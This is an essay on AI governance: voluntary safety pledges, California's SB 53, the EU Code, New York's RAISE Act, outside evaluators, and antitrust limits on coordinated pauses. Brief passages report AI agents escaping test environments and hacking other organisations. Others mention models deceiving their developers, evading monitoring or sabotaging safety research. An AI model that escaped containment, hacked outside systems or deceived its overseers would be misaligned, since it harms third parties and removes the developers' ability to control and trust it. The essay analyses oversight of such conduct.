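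The two accounts differ more in their predictions about what companies will do when the threat of law changes. If companies make promises to head off law, they should promise less as the threat recedes. Several companies did weaken their frameworks in 2025 and 2026, under an administration that was trying to stop states from regulating. But competition among them was also growing, and they gave that as their reason. The timing fits both explanations. Internal company papers might show why they signed in 2023 or why they later weakened their frameworks.

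California is more informative, because binding law was a real prospect there. The state legislature passed SB 1047 with broad bipartisan support, more than a year after the White House pledge and after the industry had reminded legislators of it. So the pledges did not satisfy most of the legislators who voted. They could have mattered only to Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill, perhaps by making it seem more respectable to wait for federal action, but his stated reasons give little sign of that.

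If the pledges did sway his decision, the companies gained about a year and a milder law. In 2025 California enacted SB 53, also by Wiener, who described it in a California State Senate press release as a bill that "codifies these voluntary commitments".

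## Have safety advocates been able to use the pledges against the companies?

SB 53 lets California fine a large AI developer for breaking its own published safety policy, a means of enforcement that safety advocates lacked in 2024. Some advocates had wanted the pledges to lead to law from the beginning. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", as Tech Monitor reported.

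Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) describes how activists use an organisation's words against it, a tactic the book calls accountability politics. For example, a government signs a human-rights declaration, perhaps with no intention of acting on it. Activists then document the gap between its words and its conduct, and the government may narrow it to save face. Keck and Sikkink expect this to work best when someone has clearly harmed identifiable people, when activists have good information, and when the target has a reputation, money or trade to lose.

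Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui (2005) found in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* that governments that ratified human-rights treaties did not generally treat their citizens better afterwards, and some treated them worse. But practices tended to improve in countries with more ties to international campaign groups. Empty promises seem to do little by themselves, but organised outsiders can sometimes use them to improve behaviour.

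This is only partly encouraging for AI. The companies do care about their reputations, but the catastrophes advocates most fear have not happened, so there are no victims to point to. Most of the relevant information is also inside the companies. Advocates should therefore do best when a promise is specific enough for outsiders to see when a company breaks it.

### From Seoul to the statute book

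The promise to publish a framework and follow it has spread furthest. The European Union's version is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts finished for the European Commission in July 2025. Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to companies whether or not they sign. A company that declines, as Meta did, has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

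AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law. The table compares the law with the Seoul text and the Code's safety chapter.

| Subject | Seoul, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | California's SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | Publish it and adhere to it | Follow it and give the regulator an unredacted copy | Publish it and comply with it |
| Risk thresholds | The company sets them, with input from trusted outsiders | The company sets them, but must cover four risks the Code names | The company sets them |
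| Risk that stays too high | Do not develop or deploy | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable | No duty to stop, unless the company's framework contains one |
| Outside evaluators | Explain how they are involved, if at all | Use them, with some exceptions | Disclose how far they were involved |
| Changes to the framework | Publish the reasons | Record what changed and why | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
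| Largest penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

California's law made some of the pledges' wording stricter. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, and failing to comply with the framework is itself a violation. A large developer that revised its framework without a clear justification, as xAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025, would now risk a fine.

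Other parts became weaker in SB 53, which leaves out two promises in the Seoul text that AGORA reproduces: to take advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including home governments where appropriate, and to abandon a model whose risks stay too high. The law requires a developer to describe its thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors, but mostly lets the developer decide what these should be.

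This gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company's framework guarantees an outside test before every release, while a rival's promises only to "consider" one. Both then release a model without a test. California can fine the first company but not its rival, and the first company's lawyers will probably recommend the vaguer wording next time. OpenAI keeps its legal duties in one document and its more ambitious promises in another, which is consistent with this incentive, although it may simply have wanted a clear compliance document.

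The Code avoids part of this problem by naming risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and similar weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. But it gives the public less information, because the full framework goes to the regulator and the company publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A European official can therefore learn more than a Californian one, but an advocacy group with no official access will probably find the California law more useful.

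For a company with yearly sales of $10 billion, the largest EU fine would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### What happened to New York's stricter bill

New York's RAISE Act was more demanding when the legislature passed it in June 2025 than it is now. That version would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators agreed to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amended version, which closely tracks California's law, on 27 March 2026.

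The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, which left them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final act omits the third-party audit requirement and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier proposals, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

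New York did keep some stricter terms. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and large developers will help pay for oversight. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). That office may matter more than the fines, because it could tighten developers' duties without new legislation.

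### Whose victory was SB 53?

One reason to call the bill a victory for the advocates is that advocacy groups proposed it. The California Legislature's analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as its sponsors. The groups used the companies' own promises to make a law look reasonable a year after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

The law itself supports the opposite reading, since one of its findings is that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" writing and publishing frameworks as a best practice. Anthropic endorsed the bill. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company had not opposed it and had only submitted comments about harmonising it with other standards. Companies seldom accept a law so calmly when it would force them to change much. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial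 Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the act against ten principles of AI governance and called the result "foundational but limited".

One way to tell the two readings apart is to look at what a leading company had to start doing when the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It probably had a framework already, but it now also had to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, report critical safety incidents, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. It could no longer punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the authorities. If one of them sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

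The Seoul text includes none of these duties. The protection for staff also helps challengers inside the companies, because a safety researcher may be the only person who knows that something has gone wrong. So the duty to publish a framework looks mostly like incumbents' practice made into law, while the reporting duties and staff protections look more like gains for the advocates.

Comparing companies' frameworks before and after the law would give better evidence. The law changed conduct if companies that had no framework published one, or if vague frameworks became precise. If precise promises became vague, it may have helped to entrench a low standard. Company emails about which clauses they tried to remove would be even better evidence. New York's experience is a warning for advocates, because a law based on existing practice became the model a stricter bill had to follow.

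### Accusing a company in public

Advocates can publicise an alleged breach of a pledge more easily than they can get a law passed. In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by publishing the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and other outside testers of each model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

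Google did not concede the point, but when it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card and a separate frontier safety report, even though the model was still labelled a preview. This was close to what the parliamentarians wanted. Their letter may have contributed, but Google had also signed the EU Code by then, and SB 53 was about to take effect. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. It defines "deploy" as making the model available for others to use. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that exemption would be hard to apply to a chatbot open to the general public, even one labelled a preview.

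Research on boycotts suggests why a letter alone might achieve little. Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examined boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005 and found that companies were more likely to give way when the boycott attracted a lot of press coverage and when their sales or reputation had already suffered. Google's AI business was growing quickly in 2025, and few customers were likely to leave over a report a few weeks late.

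In February 2026, the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's new AI safety law (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

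OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it was relying on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

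The ambiguity might help OpenAI less than it seems. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but this excuse doesn't cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. A court might therefore still have to decide what the framework meant. Only California's Attorney General can bring that case, though. The office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have become public since.

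The Midas Project did get a more precise statement of what OpenAI thought its promise meant. OpenAI has now said publicly that high cyber risk combined with long-range autonomy triggers the safeguards, so it would find it harder to release a model with both of those traits and no safeguards. This gives advocates a little leverage, but only until OpenAI changes the framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 requires little of a company, only that it "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it.

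Watchdogs can also face legal demands from the companies they criticise. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project. Johnston said OpenAI's demands included all his group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. Kwon said OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors, and that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the dispute. The subpoenas came before the Midas Project's accusation about SB 53, so they cannot have been a response to it. Even so, a group with a handful of staff needs a lawyer to answer a subpoena, and that may deter others from criticising large companies.

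In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (2015), Mary-Hunter McDonnell, King and Sarah Soule found that companies targeted by activists tended to create structures such as social-responsibility reports and board committees, and that these structures made the companies more receptive to later challenges. AI companies' risk reports and safety committees may have a similar effect, since they create an internal channel for accusations and put someone in charge of answering them.

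### When can breaking a promise be illegal?

American consumer-protection law has made voluntary promises enforceable before. No general federal law required websites to have privacy policies, but the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that broke its published policy, because the company had deceived its customers. The commission accused Facebook of doing this in 2011, and Facebook accepted an order controlling its future conduct. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

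The same approach could work for AI safety promises, but it would be harder. A regulator generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their decisions. A person who gives a social network private photographs relies on its privacy policy. Someone who pays for a chatbot probably has not read the company's promise to protect its model weights, although a bank or government department buying the same model might have. A company can also break a promise that it meant to keep. A regulator would have a stronger case if the company kept advertising a safeguard after dropping it.

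States have begun to use laws on deceptive and unfair trade practices against AI companies. In 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's law and sought to hold Altman personally liable. The complaint accuses OpenAI of knowing about ChatGPT's dangers and continuing for profit. This differs from a claim that a company ignored its frontier AI framework, but a victory for Florida would encourage other states to compare what companies say about safety with what they do.

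SB 53's rule on false statements can be enforced without finding a misled customer. It forbids developers from making materially misleading statements about the catastrophic risks their models pose, and forbids large developers from making them about whether they follow their frameworks. This gives companies a reason to be accurate, but it could also make them say less, since describing their safeguards in general terms leaves them fewer statements to defend.

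The largest legal threat at the end of 2026 came from the European Commission, which was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after AI agents at both companies got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the proceedings could open in December or slip to January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the companies' replies.

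These investigations would concern possible breaches of the AI Act, so they would not punish anyone for breaking a voluntary pledge. The pledges may still matter indirectly, because both companies signed the EU Code, in which they set out how they would assess and control risk, and officials can compare this with what happened. But the AI Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had already contested the act's reach in October, when the Commission sent its requests.

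California's law has a different gap. It covers risks from models that a company uses internally, including models that get around human oversight. But the "critical safety incidents" that a company must report generally involve death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a model broke into another company's systems and nobody was injured, the incident would probably not qualify. It might if the model had also deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Advocates could therefore have a detailed framework and still not learn from the state that an agent had escaped.

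### Letting an evaluator inside

Courts and watchdogs both need information that companies hold. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump at the White House, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves", but the signatories also promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

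Anthropic cited this promise two weeks later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and announced that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. METR, the non-profit that also tracks companies' frameworks, would publish its own conclusions. Anthropic argued that it could not make all its safety information public, because some would help attackers and some was commercially sensitive, but that an evaluator could see the private material and tell everyone else what it meant.

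METR's assessment of Anthropic began before both the accord and a similar promise Amodei made in September. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) dates the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The promises therefore did not prompt the assessment, but they would have made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to stop it.

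METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

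Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. The company's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two but a higher figure described as plausible. METR used figures from the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

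METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

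METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not accept that METR was right about the existing models. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a misleading filing could have made it liable to investors, so its lawyers may have wanted the disclosure anyway. Still, Anthropic publicly changed its position on its own safety threshold within a week of an outside assessment, and few other episodes involving these pledges come as close to outsiders having leverage over a company.

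The public could not check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable safety concern, since helping rivals move faster could make the race more dangerous. But a company that cared only about its commercial advantage would also want to withhold this information, and readers cannot separate the two motives without seeing the redacted material.

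METR had negotiated some protection against misleading redactions. It could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was still worth having. He also supported a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

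Terms like these depend on what each company will accept, and they can vary even at the same company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier review of another part of the August report, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

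Another company could satisfy a general promise to use outside evaluators by choosing a friendlier evaluator, giving it less access or keeping a veto over what it publishes. An evaluator that wants to be invited back also has some reason to be tactful, even if the company doesn't pay it. Advocates would have more secure leverage if a law or shared rule guaranteed evaluators a minimum level of access and the right to publish.

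### The Partnership on AI

Outsiders have also tried working within an industry-founded body. Amazon, Facebook, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined in January 2017. The companies gave outsiders a much larger role than they would later offer at the Frontier Model Forum. Half the board seats were for people from outside the founding companies, and the first outside directors included Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley. By 2020 the Partnership had about 100 member organisations, many of them non-profits and universities.

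The Partnership could criticise uses of AI. In 2019 it published a report on the software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court date, and warned against relying on these tools to decide whom to jail before trial. The report was useful, but following it would have required more of courts than of the companies that had founded the Partnership, whose main business was not such software.

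Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It had joined hoping that civil society could influence how companies behaved. It said that the role for civil-society groups was shrinking and that it had not seen the Partnership change its corporate members' attitudes or get them to consult such groups systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and similar technology that makes mass surveillance possible. The Partnership was unlikely to support a ban because it sought consensus among members that included sellers of facial recognition.

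Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, answered that it was working with its member companies to change their practices and would say more in the following months. The reply was partly fair, since persuading competitors and their critics to agree takes time. But after four years, the Partnership still could not point to a major product that a member had withdrawn because civil-society members objected. Its recommendations were voluntary, so a company could join the discussions and ignore what they recommended.

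The Partnership later produced detailed guidance on synthetic media and on releasing large AI models safely. Advocates who helped write it may have improved it, and some companies may have followed it. Their influence is hard to measure because persuading a company in a private meeting often leaves no public evidence.

Seats on the board did not give outsiders control of anything the companies needed. Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members' complaints carry more weight when they can credibly threaten to leave. When Access Now left, the Partnership lost one of about 100 organisations. If most of its civil-society members had agreed to leave together unless the companies met a particular demand, the companies would have had to choose between meeting it and being left with an ordinary trade association.

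## Do the leading labs' safety standards shut out smaller rivals?

Smaller and open-weight developers worry less about broken promises than about rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. A governance body can protect the leading labs from these rivals without protecting them from safety advocates, or the reverse. For example, a pledge that nobody enforces disappoints safety advocates but adds no compliance costs for a start-up.

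### How a costly rule can pay for a large company

Economists call the suspected mechanism "raising rivals' costs." *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its competitors give up. The large company loses money in the short run, and faster than its victims do. A company that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if they all stay in business. The paper mentions compulsory product standards, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant company.

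Their model has one dominant company and many small ones that take the market price as given. When a rule raises the small companies' costs, they supply less and the price goes up. The dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost, which happens when

A ÷ B > 1 + e ÷ (s × f)

A is the increase in a small company's cost of producing one more unit, and B is the increase in the dominant company's average cost. If the price rises by 1 per cent, customers buy e per cent less and small companies offer s per cent more. f is the small companies' combined market share.

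For example, if e is 0.5, s is 1 and f is a quarter, the right-hand side is 3. Suppose a rule adds 60 cents a unit to the small companies' costs and 10 cents to the dominant company's. The price rises by 20 cents, so the dominant company earns 10 cents more on each unit. If the small companies had only a tenth of the market, the price would rise by 10 cents, which would only cover the dominant company's added cost. A dominant company with almost no small rivals therefore has little to gain from such a rule.

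Much of the cost of AI safety rules is fixed, however. Writing a frontier AI framework costs about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so in this model it raises the price only if it drives small companies out or keeps new ones from entering.

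Suppose that compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Large | $10 billion | 0.05% |
| Medium | $500 million | 1% |
| Small | $20 million | 25% |

If the small developer had been earning a profit of $2 million a year, it would now lose $3 million a year and might close. If the large developer then picked up half of its sales and kept 60 cents of each dollar, it would gain $6 million, which is more than it spent on compliance. But if the rule exempted developers with revenue below $500 million, the large developer would pay $5 million and get nothing for it. So whether a rule helps incumbents in this way depends heavily on its exemptions.

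Safety standards can exclude smaller rivals even if nobody intends them to. That exclusion doesn't prove a rule is bad, because Salop and Scheffman's measure of welfare counts only customers' benefits and companies' profits. A rule that prevented an epidemic would also benefit millions of people who had never bought an AI product.

### Which developers are over the line?

The Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model by comparison with other models, so a member has to stay within about a year of the leaders. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model* that legislators have mostly preferred to use the number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model, which is easy to count and hard to fake.

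| Law | Operations used in training | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, for models presumed to pose "systemic risk" | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million a year |

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so V3 needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. V3 came close to the leading models of its day with about a third of the computation set as the European threshold and a thirtieth of that set as the American one.

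Epoch AI, a research group cited by Rijo, counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 operations by June 2025. The Forum has six members, so at least half of those developers were outside it. The European threshold thus covers some challengers, and it makes no exception for developers with low revenue. The AI Act excuses open-weight developers from some paperwork if they use a free and open-source licence, but not if the model counts as a systemic risk.

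Far fewer models exceed 10^26. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI have probably trained at least one each, and perhaps Meta has too, but companies seldom publish their computing totals. All five easily exceed the revenue threshold. In California, a developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue one must still meet some requirements, such as publishing a report with each new frontier model, but it does not have to publish a framework.

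The American threshold is based on computing power rather than capability, and outsiders mostly have to estimate how much computing power the leading companies use. If those estimates are too high, or if a developer trains as efficiently as DeepSeek did, a model could be among the most capable in the world without meeting California's legal definition of a "frontier model". However, California counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, which may bring some models over the threshold.

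California would still require a framework from a large developer that had trained even one model above the threshold, but it would not require a report on each model below it. This is mildly reassuring for small developers, because if a leading model can fall below the threshold, few of theirs are likely to exceed it. An inefficient newcomer could still exceed it with a weaker model, although the revenue test would exempt that developer from the heaviest duties.

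### The case against the word "frontier"

Yacine Jernite leads work on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, whose business depends largely on open-weight models. In a talk on 6 February 2026, *Bigger, Better, and Shinier* (Jernite, 2026), he called the term "frontier models" a misdirection and asked whom it benefits. He objected that it implies a single frontier, where bigger is better and a few companies lead.

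Jernite proposed several other frontiers. For training efficiency, he cited an Alibaba base model that cost less than $1.5 million. For size, he cited VibeThinker, a model from the Chinese company Weibo that has only 1.5 billion parameters but, he said, matched Claude 4 in mathematics and coding. He also listed transparency, speed and scientific specialisation, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures. He acknowledged an "undeniable trend" towards larger and more expensive models on more complex benchmarks, but said that much cheaper open models had gone from following to catching up.

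He thought the leading companies' lasting advantage was data about how people use their products. More users generate more data, which improves the next model and attracts more users. In his view, this gives companies reasons to concentrate data, to push users into less safe settings and to exaggerate what their systems can do and how dangerous they are. If he is right, a government that focuses on the dangerous capabilities of the leading companies' systems may overlook the main thing that keeps rivals out.

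Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, and a small model that matches Claude 4 on mathematics tests may not help someone plan a cyberattack. But the point about framing doesn't depend on the benchmark scores. Officials invite "frontier" companies to the White House and ask them how to test models, so the label brings influence, though in American state law it mainly brings duties. Small developers would presumably like to be invited without taking on the duties, but at present they tend to have neither.

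Other critics expect the duties to spread. In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would be accused of wanting strict rules "to lock in its own dominance". The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* then compared the danger to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market. In *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), an interview on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued that the industry needed competition instead of consolidation.

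### Do the exemptions answer the critics?

In a post on X, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed to SB 53's revenue threshold. He said that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, had also exempted small developers, but with a lower threshold that Anthropic had opposed. He also favoured more rigorous government tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones. He said that equating regulation with capture was too simple, because fair institutions can protect weaker parties.

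He is largely right about existing laws. A start-up with revenue of $20 million does not have to pay for the framework that SB 53 requires, so the worked example with an exemption is the relevant one. A developer whose revenue grows past $500 million faces the full duties, but a cost of $5 million would then be at most 1 per cent of its revenue, which is too little to be a barrier.

Start-ups nevertheless dispute that revenue exemptions free them from heavier compliance burdens, according to the legal website Lawfare. They could plausibly face demands that aren't written into any law. A bank might ask every AI supplier for the safety documents that large developers publish, or an investor might want assurance that a start-up could comply once it had grown.

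The exemptions also work best for small developers whose models stay behind the frontier. Some dangers, such as help with designing a dangerous virus, rise with a model's capability regardless of its developer's revenue. Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier, and he thinks good rules can leave room for them while addressing their particular risks.

The same safety test can have very different consequences for open and closed models. If a closed model fails a test for help with cyberattacks, its developer can add a filter, watch for abuse and withdraw access later. An open-weight developer needs safeguards that still work after others download and alter the model. A law requiring both developers to prevent serious misuse after release might be affordable for the closed developer but leave the open-weight developer with no legal way to release its model. Safety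 advocates could reasonably want that outcome for a sufficiently dangerous model, but it would also remove a competitor of the leading labs.

### Has anyone actually been shut out?

There is little direct evidence either way. The critics argue mostly from incentives and from what the rules might become. Jernite's slides, for instance, include no example of a developer abandoning a model because of a safety rule and no measured cost of complying with one. The Forum's membership has not changed since May 2024, but that could be because it turned applicants away or because nobody applied.

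It is also early to judge whether the standards shut out smaller rivals. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the European Commission could not fine makers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and New York's act has not yet taken effect. Companies seldom announce a decision not to train a model, so exclusion could happen without leaving a public record.

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, shows that such effects can be measurable. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside suppliers that websites use for services such as advertising and traffic measurement. Shortly after the law took effect in May 2018, websites were using about 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers, and the market had become more concentrated. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and Google's relative position improved. But the GDPR applies to companies of almost every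 size, so it is a better guide to what an AI law without exemptions for small companies might do than to what SB 53 might do.

The Forum's campaign against unauthorised distillation probably affects some rivals more immediately. A developer that can no longer copy a leading model cheaply must pay for more research and training of its own. But many people would see the campaign as protection against copying rather than unfair exclusion.

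To establish whether safety standards have already shut out smaller rivals, researchers would need data on compliance costs for developers of different sizes, applications the Forum refused, or releases that developers withdrew because of a rule. Until they have such data, the claim remains a reasonable suspicion, and it is better supported for future rules on open-weight models than for present rules.

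### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Competition law is supposed to protect smaller rivals and customers from deals among the leaders. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this group.

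A joint pause in AI development could too, as the lawyer Nicholas Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). He discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on the design:

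- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement to pause, a court might find it illegal per se.

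Felstead points out that a pause needs commitments, notifications, checks and penalties to hold, and that these would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Safety may not be an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to a safety argument about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

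The issue reached a court in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said publicly that they agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to AI services sued the companies in a proposed class action (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

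The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies agreed to something, and public support for an idea doesn't amount to a contract. But their economic worry makes sense, because companies that pause together can keep selling their existing models and spend less on the next ones without fear of being overtaken by each other.

A pause could also preserve the leader's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. If every developer stopped for a year, a company with a six-month lead would still have it at the end. If only the leaders stopped, a follower could close the gap, and Amodei says Anthropic prefers this version. It would help challengers but might be less safe if the follower was careless, so many supporters of a pause want it to cover everyone near the frontier.

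### A legal obstacle or an excuse?

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrower exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in that year's negotiations.

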